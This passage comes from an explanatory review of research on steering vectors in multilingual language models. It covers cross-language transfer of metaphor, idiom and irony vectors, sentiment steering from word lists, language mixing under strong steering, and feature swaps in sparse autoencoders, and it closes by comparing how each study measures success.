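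The figure became more common in 369 of 416 combinations of model, languages and figure, though many of the increases were small. The researchers tested simile only in English and Chinese. Without simile, the average rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4% across the other 408 combinations. The rise was statistically significant in 233 of those combinations, and 6 showed a significant fall.

| Figure of speech | Without steering | With a vector from another language |
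|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Sarcasm usually depends on a situation and a speaker's attitude. A single caption provides little of either, so the low rate for sarcasm may be due more to the task than to how the model represents sarcasm.

The next table shows how much each language gained from the other languages' vectors, and how much its own vector added in those languages. The values are in percentage points, averaged over the four models and the three figures of speech tested in all six languages.

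| Language | Gain when its vector steers other languages | Gain when other languages' vectors steer it |
|---|---|---|
| German | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| English | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Italian | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Spanish | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Chinese | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Bengali | 13.7 | 1.9 |

Vectors from other languages had the most effect on German text, but German vectors were among the weakest. The German vectors may have been weak because the researchers had only 200 examples each of German metaphor and irony. English vectors were also weak, although they generally worked best in the study by Schut and colleagues.

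Bengali vectors worked well in all the other languages but not in Bengali. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to write Bengali. The judge was also less reliable in Bengali, scoring 76 out of 100 on labelled examples of metaphor, compared with at least 86 in the other languages.

### The part the languages share

To find out how much the vectors have in common, the researchers averaged the vectors from the other five languages, or as many as had data, and steered with the result. They also did the reverse. If $m$ is this average, scaled to length 1, then

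$$r = v - (v \cdot m)\,m$$

is what remains of a language's own vector $v$ after removing the part that points in the shared direction. They rescaled $r$ before steering with it, so any loss of effect comes from its direction and not from a shorter vector. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages of continuations with the intended figure, averaged over the figures tested.

| Language of the prompt | No steering | Own vector | Average of the others | Own vector without the shared part |
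|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In English, German and Spanish, the average of the other languages' vectors worked better than the language's own vector, and taking out the shared part removed most or all of the effect. In Italian, the language's own vector worked better and kept most of its effect without the shared part. Over all models and figures, the average beat the language's own vector in 42 cases, did worse in 42 and tied in 4.

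It is less clear what the shared part represents. Figurative sentences and image captions differ in more than their figures of speech, so the vectors might partly represent those other differences. The English and Spanish metaphors also came from the same collection, which could make their vectors more alike.

The researchers tested this by steering with the average of vectors for the wrong figures of speech. For example, they steered towards metaphor with vectors for idiom, irony and sarcasm. On English and Chinese prompts, the right vectors raised the rate of the intended figure of speech by 9.2 percentage points, and the wrong ones raised it by 6.7. Nearly three quarters of the increase therefore didn't depend on which figure of speech the vectors represented. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wrong vectors did slightly better than the right ones.

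A small pilot with Qwen3-8B removed the difference between captions and other text. A language model wrote pairs of sentences with roughly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". The researchers computed vectors from 50 such pairs per language. The Chinese vector raised the rate of metaphors in English continuations from 30% to 83%, and the English vector raised the rate in Chinese continuations from 49% to 83%.

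This makes it less likely that the transfer of metaphor depends on captions. But the pilot provides almost no evidence about word meaning, though it is good evidence about style. The two sentences in each pair mean nearly the same thing, so subtracting one from the other removes most of their meaning and leaves the difference in style.

For Qwen3-8B, steering with vectors from other languages also raised the share of continuations with low coherence from 1.5% to 20.9%. Asking directly for the figure of speech produced it in 51% of continuations, compared with 20% for steering from another language.

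### Positive and negative words

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from word lists. Labelled sentences are scarce in many languages, but a lexicon of positive and negative words is easier to obtain. Their lexicon rates how pleasant each word is from 0 to 1. They kept words rated above 0.8 or below 0.2, averaged the activations over each word's tokens, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one.

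The study compared an English word list with one that pooled eleven languages, using base models with three to four billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. At the last token of every step, it changed only the activation coordinates that best separated positive words from negative ones, instead of adding the whole vector. Without this restriction, Qwen and Llama often produced gibberish.

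The pooled list worked better than the English one for most languages with little or moderate training text, such as Javanese and Estonian. Single-language lists still worked better in some cases where a model had specialised in a language. German is one of the study's four high-resource languages, along with English, Chinese and Japanese, so the main advantage of pooling doesn't extend to it.

Laurent and colleagues partly attribute the advantage to vector length. English vectors are long compared with the activations of languages with little training text, so adding one can push an activation outside the range the model normally uses for that language. They call the result "linguistic collapse". Pooling shortens the vector because the parts that differ between languages partly cancel, as they do in the averages Dumas and colleagues used.

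The pooled vector could work better because it points in a better direction or only because it is shorter and so changes the model's activations less. Scaling the English vector down to the same length would distinguish between these explanations. The pooled list also includes words from the language being steered, so the pooled vector's success isn't evidence that a vector transfers to a language it wasn't built from.

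The method starts from words, but averaging over all the positive words keeps their shared pleasantness and loses most of what distinguishes "love" from "holiday". Deng and colleagues, by contrast, kept the features that one word shares across three languages.

### When steered text mixes languages

Scherbakov and colleagues measured language mixing directly. They used 20 of their feature pairs to steer Qwen3-8B while it answered three everyday questions, such as how to spend a weekend, in the five languages of the stories plus Korean and Arabic. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how much it mixed languages or writing systems. The researchers also counted tokens in a different script from the prompt's.

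| Prompt language | Steering strength | Concept (0–2) | Mixing (0–2) | Tokens in another script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0% |
| | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0% |
| | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Mandarin | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 4% |
| | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 42% |
| | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 39% |
| Russian, Korean, Arabic | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 3% |
| | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 61% |
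| | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 75% |

At the two higher strengths, nothing useful carried over. The average concept score was exactly 0.10 because one of the 20 pairs got a perfect score and the rest got zero. That pair was about using the first person, and the model wrote "I" over and over. The model also repeated itself in general, and at a strength of 0.5, about half to two thirds of all three-word sequences were repeats, depending on the script.

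The multilingual test shows how text breaks down under excessive steering, but leaves open how well the vectors would work in Korean or German at a normal strength. The researchers scaled the vectors differently here than in their main experiment, which made the same nominal strength 10 to 16 times stronger. A strength of 0.1 in this table corresponds to between 1.0 and 1.6 in the main experiment, where they went no higher than 0.5. At the main experiment's strengths, steering worked for nearly all of the concepts, though the prompts were in English.

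The script count also misses switches between languages that share a script, such as a Spanish answer turning into English. The 0% for English, German and Spanish therefore doesn't mean that the answers stayed in one language. The mixing score can detect such switches, and it rose with steering strength for these languages too.

The foreign words may come from the vectors themselves. When the researchers decoded them with the logit lens, the vector for cooperation promoted Korean words for "together" and "each other" and a Japanese word for "mutually", although none of the stories were in Korean or Japanese. Of the 1,036 vectors in Qwen3-8B, 376 promoted a token in a script that the stories didn't use, and for 144 of these the researchers found words that fit the concept.

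Many of the promoted tokens are pieces of words. For the meaning "instant gratification", Qwen3-8B and two other models promoted "immedi", the start of "immediately". For "international agreements", Llama 3.1 8B promoted "gemeins", the start of German "gemeinsam" ("jointly"), alongside English "agree" and "joint". The model may complete such a piece as a different word, as with "Rou" and "Lie", and it may also continue in a different language.

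This suggests that mixing arises because a vector promotes related words in several languages at once, while the rest of the activation normally promotes words in the language of the text. If the vector is strong enough, it outweighs the rest of the activation, and the tokens it promotes most dominate the output, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues would predict. These tokens differ a lot between models. When the researchers compared the top 20 tokens for the same concept in two models, on average only about 3% of the tokens on either list appeared on both, even though the models arranged the concepts in much the same way relative to one another.

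### Swapping features that look shared

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) asked whether features that are active in two languages have the same function in both. They gave five small models school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

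They then ran each written solution through the model again and used an autoencoder that keeps 128 features active at each token. They paired tokens equally far from the end of two solutions to the same problem, one in each language. When a feature was active in both tokens, they replaced its value in one language with its value in the other. They left all other features unchanged, along with the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild. If the shared features were interchangeable, the swap should hardly have changed the model's next-token probabilities after the solution.

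The table gives the range across layers for four of the models.

| Model | Active features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the most probable next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% to 96% | 18% to 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11% to 62% | 17% to 36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% to 51% | 13% to 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% to 6% | 9% to 18% |

Gemma shared by far the most features, yet swapping them could change the prediction in more than half of the cases, partly because there were more to swap. At layer 15, the researchers replaced about 124 of Gemma's 128 active features, compared with about seven in a typical layer of Llama. When they divided the change in next-token probabilities by the number of features swapped, Gemma's features were about as disruptive as Llama's in most layers.

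The researchers also trained a second kind of autoencoder that rewards using similar features for the same problem in different languages. It made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer of every model, but swaps became less disruptive per feature in only 39 of 78 layers. Those 39 included all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models and none of the 16 in Gemma. In layer 17 of Llama, the share of common features rose from 6% to 9%, while the disruption per feature more than tripled.

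This is the same problem that Zhou and colleagues found with their similarity index, but here it affects single features. The features may still have related functions. The model wrote each solution separately, so the German one may be stating the answer where the French one is still explaining a step, and the same feature could rightly have different values. Values from the same problem usually disrupted the model less than shuffled values or values from a different problem, so the shared features carry some common information.

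The study provides little evidence about word meaning, because the most consistently shared features responded to things like the punctuation at the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer. Its main relevance to "love" and "red" is that a feature's Spanish value may not work in German, even if the feature is active in both languages.

### Why a tone is easier to move than a word

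These studies can't be ranked by their success rates, because they count different things as success.

| Study | What counts as success | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | The answer contains or begins with an accepted word for the target | Word meaning |
| Schut and colleagues | The target word appears in a coherent sentence | Word meaning and topic |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | The text expresses the concept, fits the prompt and is fluent | Attitude and behaviour |
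| Liu and colleagues | The continuation contains the figure of speech | Style |
| Laurent and colleagues | The text has the intended sentiment | Tone |
| Bogdanov and Huang | The next-token probabilities hardly change | Features of written reasoning |

A longer text offers many chances to succeed. Suppose that a continuation has ten phrases and that each has an independent 1% chance of being a metaphor. The chance of at least one metaphor is then

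$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

With these invented numbers, if steering raises the chance per phrase to 2%, the rate for the whole text is 18.3%. Steering too weak to determine any single word can thus nearly double the rate for the whole text. To get "rouge", however, steering has to make the model choose that particular word within the first few tokens.

A text can also express a tone such as compassion without using any particular word for it. Scherbakov and colleagues counted how often Qwen3-8B used the 20 words most typical of each concept when they steered it in English. Across 20 concepts, these words rose from 1.9% of the text to 4.0% at a steering strength of 0.5. Concepts with a larger increase tended to have better steering scores, but the correlation was only 0.36.

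The vectors don't depend much on particular words either. For ten concepts, the researchers replaced the 30 most typical words on each side of the English stories with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 to the originals.

A stricter test of word meaning would use stories that differ in a single noun. Researchers could write matched Spanish stories about a "falda" (skirt) and a "vestido" (dress), subtract the average activations for the dress stories from those for the skirt stories, and add the resulting vector while the model writes in German about someone getting dressed. If the meaning transfers, "Rock" (skirt) should become more common than "Kleid" (dress), and reversing the vector should have the opposite effect. Both words suit the same topic and tone, so a general shift in style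 couldn't produce that result.
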